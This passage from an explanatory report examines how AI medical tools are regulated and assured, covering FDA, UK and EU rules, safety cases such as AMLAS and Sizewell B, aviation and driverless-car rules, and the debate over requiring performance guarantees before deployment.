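| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| An evaluation of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

"We did not expect three," one of the researchers, Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, says in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

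The method probably misses some studies, because a hospital may register a trial without using the product's commercial name, and researchers may have tested the software before it had one. It would also be unreasonable to expect a survival trial for each of the 1,357 devices. About 78% of them are for radiology, according to The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes*, and a program that measures a lung nodule affects survival only indirectly. But a trial can measure more immediate effects, such as missed cancers or time to treatment, and the review found a registered prospective trial of any kind for only one device in 40.

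An earlier study, Hayes (2025), reports a less bleak figure: 505 of 903 AI devices (55.9%) had a clinical performance study available when the FDA cleared them. This is a less demanding standard than an outcome trial, because a performance study might measure only how often the software agrees with radiologists on stored scans. The lack of a performance study for the other 398 devices is arguably more worrying than the missing outcome trials, because it leaves hospitals with little basis even for guessing at sensitivity. Some of those manufacturers may have given the FDA data that the public can't see.

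Lunde and colleagues want the FDA to demand evidence in stages, as it does for drugs. According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, manufacturers would test a tool on representative past cases before clearance, study it in real workflows around the time of clearance, and run outcome trials at several centres afterwards. Until then, the researchers suggest that each hospital keep a formulary of AI tools that it has vetted against local standards and continues to track.

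### Grading the risk of generative AI

Most authorised devices are predictive models with one defined task. Generative systems are harder to fit into the existing process because a user can ask them almost anything. MedTech Dive reported in 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes one, made by UpDoc, that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Its language model talks to the patient, but the conversation is backed by a fixed protocol and supervised by clinicians, so the device has much less autonomy than a doctor. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, has an interest in showing that they can.

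On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. In it, the agency says that it is not proposing a change of policy and leaves open whether current law would permit the ideas discussed.

The paper suggests grading each function on two axes. One measures how independently the software acts, from giving general information, through directing someone to do something, to acting under supervision and finally acting alone. The other measures how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics describes several of the paper's examples:

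| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software advises | Hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Software acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The agency would judge an output by its effect in practice, so adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't make a firm instruction any less directive. It might rate a tool for patients as riskier than the same tool for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. It would also count false alarms as well as missed diagnoses. A chatbot that sends every user to the emergency department never misses a heart attack, but it also sends many people who don't need emergency care.

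Covington notes that the paper doesn't connect the grid to Classes I to III or specify how much evidence each region would require. Developers can therefore place a product on the grid without learning what they have to prove.

### Examining software like a doctor

Medical schools don't test students on every patient they will ever meet. They examine a sample of skills and then supervise the graduates in practice. The FDA is considering something similar for generative AI, beginning with benchmarks that cover ten elements:

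- Three concern safety: recognising emergencies, staying within the intended task and admitting uncertainty.
- Four concern clinical skill: knowledge, gathering information, calculation and communication.
- Two concern consistency: whether answers hold up when a question is repeated or reworded, and whether performance differs between groups of patients.
- One applies to agents, systems that carry out several steps on their own.

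The manufacturer would have to test the finished product, not just the underlying language model, against pass marks fixed in advance. The judges would have to be independent of the company. A language model could serve as a judge if it were equally independent.

Clinical confirmation would follow. Innolitics lists five methods in order of increasing rigour: running the device on past patients' data, silent running (shadow deployment), conversations with trained actors, review of real cases by clinicians, and a prospective study. The FDA suggests some devices would not need a prospective study.

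The main problem that Bean and colleagues found with chatbots that advise the public is that users do much worse than the chatbot does alone, and the cheaper methods could miss it. Past data and silent running can't show what users do with an answer. Trained actors may describe their symptoms more completely than the public does, and clinicians who review a transcript may understand advice that the patient ignored. Of the five methods, only a prospective study with ordinary users would measure the whole loss of accuracy.

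The paper also leaves the pass mark unsettled. For questions with no single right answer, it suggests comparing the device with either the consensus of a panel of clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". These standards are very different, since a panel can correct one member's mistake. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a device-regulation expert at a law firm, criticises the paper for not discussing how developers should derive their acceptance criteria. Lenz thinks that question should come before any discussion of test methods. The agency also asks for advice on sample sizes, so both the bound and the confidence level remain open.

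The FDA had received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice by the time RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, published its report *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the two axes to decide how much evidence a product needs, but not as a new classification system. The Chamber wants objective criteria with worked examples, and it fears that sharp boundaries on the grid would lead companies to design around the categories instead of the risks. It also rejects general "competency" and prefers tests of each task a device is meant to perform.

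The Chamber represents companies that would bear the cost of regulation, but it is right about tasks, because a system with a high overall score on ten elements could still be dangerously weak in one.

### Less proof before sale, more checking after it

The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for stronger monitoring once it is on sale. This monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for drift.

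If a chatbot that advises 10,000 patients a month makes no dangerous errors in 299 test cases, its true rate of dangerous errors is below 1% with 95% confidence. In the worst case, 100 patients a month would receive dangerous advice. If the FDA instead accepts 59 error-free cases, the bound rises to 5% and the worst case to 500 patients a month. At a true rate of 5%, clinicians who review 100 random conversations a month would almost certainly see at least one dangerous error in the first month ($1 - 0.95^{100} = 99.4\%$), but by then about 500 patients would already have received dangerous advice.

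In this example the manufacturer saves only 240 test cases, which would hardly justify the risk. It would save much more if the alternative were a year-long prospective study that delayed a useful product. The harm from an error depends on the medical condition, so a month of poor advice about poison ivy is tolerable while a month of wrong decisions about strokes is not.

Innolitics strongly favours the trade. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a model in one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Both points are true, but companies would also earn revenue while the evidence accumulates, and patients would bear more of the early risk. Lenz doubts that the FDA will go through with it. Earlier FDA guidance allowed evidence collected after sale to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the device centre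 has been reluctant to use that option.

Lenz also observes that the proposed monitoring may require new legal powers. If the FDA relaxed its pre-sale requirements and then found that it couldn't enforce the monitoring, patients would lose one protection without gaining the other.

### Learner plates in the United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British device regulator, set up an independent National Commission on AI in September 2025, and the Commission's final report came out a year later. Its main proposal, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), is staged authorisation, which the Commission compares to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight restrictions, and the regulator would permit wider use as evidence of safety and performance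 accumulated.

In the first stage of the report's plan, according to the health-technology news site HTN, manufacturers would work only with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI, with extra risk controls and a plan for gathering the evidence needed for full authorisation. The Commission also wants wider use of regulatory sandboxes, continuous monitoring throughout a device's life, a public source of safety information on each device, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA.

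Staged authorisation could produce a statistical bound in a reasonable time. If a sepsis alert misses none of 299 septic patients, that can show its miss rate is below 1%. A hospital with six septic patients a week would need about 50 weeks to see that many, and five such hospitals would need ten weeks. But providers that are ready for AI will probably be large and well staffed, so a model fully licensed on results from London might still need a local test in a small coastal hospital.

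The comparison with learner drivers also depends on the supervisor being able to catch mistakes. A driving instructor can see the road and reach the brake, but a wrong answer from the model can mislead the radiologist who is supposed to catch it. Supervisors in the first stage should therefore record their own judgement before they see the model's, at least in a sample of cases.

The Commission's evidence is strongest on what people want. It gathered views from more than 12,000 people, and researchers spoke at greater length with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. Accuracy was the public's top priority, and people regarded human oversight as a critical condition. A separate call for evidence drew 761 responses. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents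 did not think current regulation was sufficient. Respondents chose to take part, so this figure doesn't represent the country. *AI in healthcare*, a summary by the law firm Browne Jacobson, describes the prevailing view as a wish for significant reform but not a complete overhaul.

Nobody can know whether staged authorisation prevents harm until a regulator tries it. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the National Health Service has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the necessary scale. The HRA (2026), which oversees health research in England, asked for more clarity about when work on AI counts as research. Hospitals would need to know this before the first stage began, because research usually requires separate approval.

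The recommendations have no legal force. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) says a separate cross-government response will follow but gives no date.

### Accuracy as a legal duty in Europe

In the European Union, medical software needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation. For most diagnostic software, the manufacturer must first satisfy a notified body, an organisation authorised by a national government to assess products. The manufacturer must supply clinical evidence and keep collecting it after the product goes on sale. As in the United States, this evidence supports using a product for a stated purpose but does not establish how the product will perform in each hospital.

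The EU's 2024 AI Act adds duties that come closer to a performance guarantee. AI devices that need a notified body's assessment generally count as high-risk systems. Their manufacturers must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, maintain it throughout the system's life, and state the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. The data they use must take account of the setting where the system will be used. Hospitals must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and tell the manufacturer about serious problems.

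The Act does not define "appropriate" numerically, so assessors and the people who write technical standards will have to decide what it means for each kind of device. A published accuracy figure would still help buyers, who could compare it with their own results and ask the manufacturer to explain any difference.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, to high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency patient triage. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, a 12-month delay. Device law continues to apply in the meantime, but it has no equivalent of the Act's detailed duties for hospitals.

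### Who answers for performance at one hospital?

American hospitals and manufacturers each tend to say that the other should monitor AI tools after deployment. Hospitals and medical groups, commenting on an earlier FDA request about performance in real use, said that monitoring was needed but should be the manufacturers' responsibility, MedTech Dive reported. The AHA (2025) asked for post-deployment evaluation standards for vendors and developers. Provider groups repeated the demand for generative AI in October 2026, arguing that the companies that make the tools are best equipped to evaluate them, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026).

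Some manufacturers want fewer duties. One of their trade associations, MDMA, told the FDA that models which don't change by themselves may carry less risk and need no monitoring after sale. The British breast-screening site is a good counterexample, because new software on the mammography machines disrupted an AI tool that had not itself changed.

That case also weakens the hospitals' position. The manufacturer of the AI tool may not have known about the upgrade, and only the hospital could have rerun its local test before using the new images. In other cases only the manufacturer can act. If a company builds a device on another firm's language model and that firm updates the model overnight, the hospital may notice only odd answers a few weeks later. A workable division would make manufacturers responsible for the model, its updates and the tools for testing it, and hospitals responsible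 for their equipment, patients and workflow. They would have to share outcome data, since neither can calculate a local error rate without it.

The FDA has not decided how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional bodies, a question it raises in its discussion paper. At a meeting of its advisers in November 2024, some panel members questioned whether the agency should be involved at all, because it does not regulate the practice of medicine. According to RAPS, one of them, Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo, considered local governance more important than national governance because "value sets are often local". Until someone assigns the duty, an American hospital can buy a cleared device without anyone being required to measure how well it works there.

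### Models that hospitals build themselves

Some hospitals develop their own models, as the University of California San Diego did with COMPOSER. These models don't fit neatly into a system that regulates manufacturers who sell products.

European law explicitly allows a hospital to make and use its own device without a CE mark if it doesn't transfer the device to another organisation and no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs at an appropriate level of performance. The device must still meet the general safety requirements, and the hospital must run a quality management system, document the device and review experience of its use. American law is less clear, because the FDA regulates medical devices but not medical practice, and a model that doctors build for their own patients has features of both.

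In 2026 Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, proposed a separate regime for academic medical centres. Such a regime could suit local guarantees well. A centre develops its model on patients from the same population it will treat, and large centres often have the specialists and records needed to test the model. The centre also controls updates to the model, so nobody outside can change it without warning.

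A team that has spent years building a model shouldn't be the only judge of whether it works, so someone outside the team should set the pass mark and check the labels. Permission to use the model should cover only the hospital where it was tested. If that hospital gave the model to a neighbouring hospital, the neighbour would need to test it again on its own patients.

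## How do other safety-critical fields make proof a condition of use?

Before a reactor starts up or a new type of airliner carries passengers, its makers have to convince an outside authority that it is safe. Under new United Nations rules, companies that make driverless cars must do the same. Good test results alone have never been enough in these fields, partly because testing can't establish the very low failure rates some of them need. Nuclear and vehicle regulators also want a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe.

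### A claim and the argument for it

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues explain in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025) that a safety case starts from a claim that a system is safe for a particular use. An argument splits the claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. Whoever writes the safety case also has to state the context, meaning the conditions and assumptions under which the argument holds. If those conditions change, the conclusion might change too.

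Hospital A might claim that its sepsis alert is acceptably safe on the adult medical wards from January to June. The context would include the software version, the laboratory equipment and the staffing. The hospital could then argue hazard by hazard:

| Hazard | Claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alert misses a septic patient | It flags at least 85% of them, and nurses still check everyone else as before | Silent trial with at most four misses among 59 septic patients; audit of nurses' checks | Nurses check unflagged patients less often once the alert is live |
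| False alarms delay other care | Nurses can answer 35 alerts a week | Alert counts from the trial; staff rotas | Alerts cluster at night, when fewer nurses work |
| The alert comes too late | Staff see it within 15 minutes of the result that triggered it | Time stamps from the trial | Results reach the system late at weekends |
| A change makes the alert worse | The hospital would notice and switch it off | Monitoring plan; rehearsal of the shutdown | The vendor updates the software without notice |

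The performance guarantee is only part of the claim. If nurses trust the alert and watch patients less closely, it could still flag 85% of septic patients while the other 15% get worse care than before.

### The York method

Researchers at the University of York have developed a way to write safety cases for machine-learning components, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out the first version. It has six stages:

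1. Define what the component does, where it will work and which hazards it could contribute to.
2. Turn the resulting safety requirements into measurable requirements for the model.
3. Show that the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete enough.
4. Justify the choice of model and how developers trained it.
5. Verify the model on cases that it did not meet in training.
6. Test it on the equipment that will run it, and monitor it in use.

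Paterson and colleagues give the example of a car that must recognise stop signs. Engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable. The car's camera captures each sign in many video frames, so the model can miss a sign in one frame and still detect it in another. Taking this and braking distance into account, the engineers require the model to detect a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. They then choose a minimum score for the model, which it must also reach in rain, fog and glare. A hospital that followed this order would first decide how many patients may wait too long for antibiotics, then work out what sensitivity the alert needs.

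In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a research model that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for sepsis patients in intensive care. The model had learned from hospital records which doses tended to precede survival. Clinical experts helped define four dangerous decisions, and the researchers counted how often clinicians had made each one when the patient's condition made it possible.

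| Dangerous decision | Clinicians' record |
|---|---|
| Little or no treatment for very low blood pressure | 53.7% of 29,089 decisions |
| Maximum vasopressor dose despite high blood pressure | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| No fluids despite low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 53.8% of 661 |
| Maximum fluids despite normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 37.4% of 9,409 |

Some of these decisions were probably deliberate. For example, patients with certain brain haemorrhages may need unusually high blood pressure, and the data probably still included some dying patients whose low blood pressure doctors had chosen not to treat.

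Over all 984,269 decisions in the data, clinicians made one of the four dangerous choices 2.2% of the time, and the AI Clinician recommended one 2.0% of the time. The researchers retrained the model with a penalty for each dangerous choice, which lowered the model's rate to 1.9%. The gain is small for a model trained to avoid these choices, especially since the researchers measured it on the training data. A few lines of ordinary code could have ruled out all four choices, but they would also have ruled out the exceptions that doctors make on purpose.

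Festor and colleagues left out two parts of the method, data management and testing on the wards, and did not estimate how the dangerous choices affected patients. Their list of hazards is probably the most useful result, because another team can check any sepsis model against it.

Such lists are never complete. Paterson and colleagues describe a prostate cancer tool that could correctly report cancer but mark too little of it on the map of the tissue, a hazard its designers had missed and that use in clinics revealed. AMLAS also includes little about the people who use a model. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* argues that this kind of safety case helps to assure the AI itself but doesn't fully address how clinicians interact with it. The chatbot and Nigerian studies found that much of a model's accuracy can be lost in that interaction.

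### One failure in a thousand

The primary protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, is meant to act when something goes wrong with the reactor. It runs on about 100,000 lines of software. Engineers state its reliability as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when it has to act. The requirement was $10^{-3}$, or one failure in 1,000 demands.

The miss rate of a sepsis alert is the same kind of quantity. Hospital A's guarantee allows a miss rate of 15%, which is 150 times what the Sizewell requirement allows. With six septic patients a week, an alert that met the Sizewell requirement would miss about one patient every three years.

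The original requirement for Sizewell was $10^{-4}$. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) describes the evidence that assessors considered, which included how the software was developed, extensive tests, and a mathematical analysis of the code that was the largest of its type. All of this evidence had gaps. Some of the most complex code could not be analysed, and the tests did not represent the demands the system would face in operation, so nobody could calculate a failure rate from them. The experts agreed that the evidence supported $10^{-3}$ but not $10^{-4}$. A fresh look at the safety case for the whole plant then showed that $10^{-3}$ was enough.

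The figure of $10^{-3}$ failures per demand came from expert judgement. Showing it by testing alone, with 99% confidence, takes about 4,600 representative demands without a failure. Engineers ran a statistical test on the Sizewell software only after licensing. The experts' rejection of the stronger claim is reassuring, but a sceptic could reply that the pass mark changed after the results were known.

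Sizewell also has a much simpler, hard-wired backup. Littlewood shows how a backup of this kind could support a far stronger claim:

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le P(\text{software fails}) \times P(\text{backup has a design fault})$$

If the software fails once in 10,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the backup contains any design fault, the two together fail at most once in a million demands. This assumes that whether the backup has a fault is independent of when the software fails. Littlewood finds this more plausible than assuming that two complex programs fail independently. A hard case can make both programs fail, but it can't create a design fault in a backup that has none.

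A hospital could use this argument for an opioid pump with a simple dose limit, but not for diagnosis.

### Trusting the process in aviation

Testing cannot establish failure rates as low as flight-critical software needs, so aviation authorities concentrate on how engineers develop the software. They write down each requirement, trace it to the code that implements it and test that code, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. Littlewood objects that good practice is necessary but that there is no evidence it is sufficient for such low failure rates, though he accepts that the safety records of recent airliners bore out engineers' claims for them.

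Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer argue in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that machine learning fits this process badly. A network's behaviour comes from its training data, so engineers can't trace each of its numbers back to a written requirement. Engineers also normally measure how much of the code their tests exercise, to find any parts they forgot to test. This check is useless for a neural network because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

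Regulators have begun with functions that can do little harm. The US Federal Aviation Administration agreed on a way to certify a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to a pilot, who can ignore them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) planned at first to accept no learned components in the two most critical classes of equipment. It also limited applications to supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service.

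EASA's rules are unfinished. In November 2025 it proposed general standards for AI that assists people or works alongside them. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the standards to particular areas of aviation. In June EASA also proposed guidance on systems that act with little or no human involvement. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the industry's standard for machine learning in aircraft as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

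In a conference paper, EASA (2026) says that AI "cannot lower safety expectations" and that putting a human in the loop is not enough alone. It wants regulators to ask whether that person could realistically do what is expected of them when something goes wrong.

### Driverless cars without a fixed pass mark

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists the main duties of manufacturers. They must run an audited safety management system covering the vehicle's whole life, and show that their simulators and other test environments are credible. They must also demonstrate that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. Once it is on the road, they must monitor and report on its performance, and the vehicle must record safety data.

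The draft UN rules for autonomous vehicles did not set a single pass mark for the standard "at least as well as a competent human," as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out. In a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass/fail tests.

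Regulators had little choice but to rely on safety cases, since test-driving alone can't show before a self-driving car goes on sale that its death rate matches that of human drivers. But two authorities could read the same safety case and disagree about what counts as an unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* describes an attempt to make such disagreements less likely with explanations and examples.

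The United States voted for the global rules, but its regulator is still working on voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the agency opened a year-long public comment period in July on topics that might include the safety case.

| | Sizewell B software | Aircraft software | Driverless vehicles (UN rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must show | A failure probability of $10^{-3}$ per demand, as part of the plant's safety case | A development process as rigorous as the hazard requires | No unreasonable risk, and driving at least as good as a competent human's |
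| Whom it must convince | The nuclear regulator | The aviation authority | A national approval authority, where the country uses one |
| What happened or must happen afterwards | Statistical testing after licensing | Reassessment after changes; for AI, data recording to support monitoring and investigations | Continuous monitoring, reporting and data recording |

### Decisions about people

Courts, welfare agencies and lenders also use predictions that can do serious harm. A score can influence whether a defendant is jailed before trial, whether social workers investigate a family or whether someone gets a loan. Discrimination and credit laws cover some of these uses, but developers have often been able to sell such tools without showing an outside authority that the resulting decisions do more good than harm. The EU's AI Act will impose new duties on many of these developers from December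 2027.

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue against any system that uses machine learning to predict a person's future and bases a decision about that person on the prediction. Developers usually defend such systems as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues argue that they fail by these standards because of problems that better engineering can't easily fix.

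One reason is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A model might correctly predict that a defendant will miss a court date, but the best response is a reminder and a bus ticket. Another is that the data rarely measure what matters. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the records show who was arrested, which also depends on where the police patrol. The researchers add that many social outcomes are hard to predict at all, that populations change, and that people often can't contest a score. They examined eight consequential systems, including the COMPAS tool for predicting reoffending, and found that their objections applied to every one. They conclude that developers should have to show that a system is not harmful.

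Medicine has had the same measurement problem. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) studied an American program that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated how sick Black patients were.

Judges make predictions too, and theirs may be worse than an algorithm's. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues simulated bail decisions in New York City. They estimated that an algorithm could cut what they call crime, mainly failure to appear in court, by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or jail up to about 42% fewer people with no increase in crime.

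This is a strong answer to anyone who would compare algorithms with perfect decisions, but a weaker one to Wang and colleagues, who mainly want developers to prove their case. The simulation assumes that judges would follow the algorithm. It also estimates how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, because nobody can observe that. A hospital that tests only flagged patients has a similar gap in its data, but it can audit some of the others more easily than a court can release people at random.

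### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

The person who writes a safety case usually works for the organisation seeking approval, and is paid to show that the system is safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that this encourages confirmation bias. People who set out to support a conclusion tend to find evidence for it and overlook the rest.

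The best-known example of a failed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, largely because its writers assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway.

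Leveson's remedy is to make engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe. Haddon-Cave wanted operators to write the documents themselves instead of leaving them to contractors, and wanted the documents shortened and renamed "risk cases". In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask authors to record defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false, and then answer each one. The last column of hospital A's table is a small example.

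These proposals are sensible, but a determined author can write weak objections and rebut them. Who chooses the hazards probably matters more. The AI Clinician's team, which included researchers who had built the model, picked the four dangerous decisions with expert advice. An intensive care doctor from another hospital might have picked different ones, such as giving extra fluids to patients with heart failure, which Festor and colleagues mention as a hazard for future work.

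### What hospitals can borrow

Much of this would work in medicine with little change. NHS Digital already advises manufacturers on applying AMLAS to health care in its *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*. Hospitals could also copy how aviation handles changes. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that under EASA's guidance, any change to the platform that runs a model requires an analysis of what engineers need to reassess. If the British breast-screening site had applied such a rule to its mammography machines, it could have retested its AI tool before the upgrade that tripled the recall rate.

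If a hospital also logs every score, the inputs and software version that produced it, and what staff did next, an investigator can later work out whether the alert failed or nobody responded to it.

Other industries' practice of approving a design once and then using it widely is harder to copy in health care. Aircraft of the same type are nearly identical, and their pilots train on that type. Hospitals differ much more, as the Epic studies showed, and Littlewood notes that even ordinary software can be much more reliable at one site than at another. A manufacturer could write the parts of a safety case that cover the model and its training, but each hospital would have to add its own evidence about patients, equipment and staff, which may be a heavy burden for a small hospital.

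Harm is also harder to trace in medicine than in aviation. An aircraft crash is obvious, and investigators can usually find the cause. But more than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, and doctors still debate the right balance of fluids and vasopressors. If a patient dies after a bad recommendation, the death may look like any other from sepsis.

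Suppose a hospital treats 100 such patients a year and expects 40 to die. A model that caused five more deaths would raise the total to 45, but chance alone would produce 45 or more deaths nearly one year in five. Reports from service, on which the UN vehicle rules rely heavily, would therefore protect patients less well than they protect road users. To detect the five extra deaths, the hospital would need a comparison group and probably data from many other hospitals.

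## Should a guarantee be required before deployment?

Supporters of a requirement usually ask for less than proof that a tool is safe. For language models that decide on their own how urgently a patient needs care, *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) asks for evidence of safe behaviour "under realistic uncertainty", because tidy test cases could never have exposed the dangerous failures. A comparable requirement for a sepsis alert would be a bound on missed cases based on local patients, like hospital A's fictional guarantee. Most opponents agree that such evidence is worth having but disagree with supporters about whether patients should have to wait for it.

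### People who did not choose the risk

Probably the most basic reason to demand evidence before deployment is that patients suffer most of the harm if a system fails but have no say in whether it is used. A patient who arrives feverish and confused doesn't know which alert the ward uses and can't ask for a different one. The vendor, meanwhile, gains from the sale, and the hospital may save money.

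Asking for consent solves only part of the problem. In *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025) would give patients a choice about tools that interact with them directly, but would not require consent for other tools. A patient could, for example, ask for a human instead of Consent-GPT, an imaginary chatbot that explains an operation beforehand. But patients would apparently have no say over a sepsis alert, which doesn't interact with them, even though its mistakes could kill them.

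A fair requirement has to compare the tool with the care patients would otherwise get, because that care also carries risks they didn't choose, such as a tired nurse overlooking sepsis.

Clinical Services Journal's *Public back new NHS App functions, but many remain cautious about AI* reports a survey in which the British public put safety, human oversight and regulation ahead of speed or convenience. In the same survey, 49% would use a proposed AI "doctor" for non-urgent care and 32% would not. One of the 20 participants in the study *Cautious optimism* accepted that some harm is inevitable but wanted regulators to state "acceptable bounds" on it, which is close to a performance guarantee. But people may answer differently when they are ill and waiting. In a survey from King's Health Partners (2026), a quarter of those who had used AI instead of seeing a GP said they did so because NHS waits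 were too long.

### Tools that never worked

Raji, Kumar and colleagues argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that nobody should presume an AI product works. They studied 283 failures from 2012 to 2021, drawn from a database that journalists help compile. Some products attempted tasks that no model could do, such as inferring criminality from a face. Others had engineering faults, broke down in real conditions or never had the abilities their sellers advertised.

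A testing company used voice recognition to look for cheating in English exams that foreign students had taken in the UK, and classed 97% of the tests as suspicious. The Home Office began cancelling visas even though it had no expertise to check the results. In Idaho, developers discarded two-thirds of their historical records because of errors, then used the rest to build a formula to limit disabled people's Medicaid support.

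Raji and colleagues point out that a product's costs and benefits need weighing only if it works, since a product that doesn't work has no benefits to set against the harm. They conclude that adequate assessment should be a "minimum requirement for mass deployment".

A database of failures can't show how often AI products fail, because it leaves out the ones that worked. The researchers also ask for less than a performance guarantee, setting aside rare, unforeseeable errors to focus on basic functionality, which a hospital could often check in days on past cases. The infant kidney model that did no better than guessing in its silent trial would have failed such a check on recent local cases. Their evidence therefore strongly supports a quick minimum test for every tool, but it doesn't show whether a hospital must also establish a tight bound on errors.

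### An explanation is not evidence

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current methods for explaining a model's answers are unlikely to support decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation instead, and warn against requiring explanations. One such method is a heat map of the pixels that influenced an answer. The map might highlight part of a lung, but the doctor couldn't tell from it whether the model detected a collapsed lung or a chest drain.

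The methods don't seem to have improved enough to change this conclusion. In April 2026, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* still described them as unstable and insufficiently validated. *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations can even make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

Some ethicists reply that doctors may get better results from a slightly less accurate model that they understand. They may be right, but a hospital could find out only by measuring those results. Allen and colleagues make a similar point about paracetamol. Evidence that it is effective justifies prescribing it, even though doctors don't fully know how it works.

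### Once a tool is in place

Supporters of testing first also worry that institutions keep tools that have failed. Raji and colleagues describe a facial-recognition pilot that New York's transit authority continued even though it reportedly had a 100% error rate. An Indiana governor kept an automated welfare system, bought under a $1.4 billion contract, after application denials rose by 54%. In Idaho, officials who reviewed appeals thought they lacked both the authority and the expertise to question the formula's results.

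These government programmes became notorious, so they may not be typical of hospitals. But hospitals also have reasons to keep a tool, since managers have spent money on it and staff have rearranged their work around it. If staff have also lost some skill at working unaided, as may have happened to the Polish endoscopists, removing the tool could itself cause harm. CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* quotes Maulin Shah of the Providence health system on the "pressure to get this stuff into people's hands". There is less guidance on removing it. *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (2025) reports that few standard protocols exist for managing models over their lifetimes.

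A hospital can name someone who can switch the tool off, keep the old procedure ready, and insist on a contract that lets it stop paying if the tool fails.

### What delay costs

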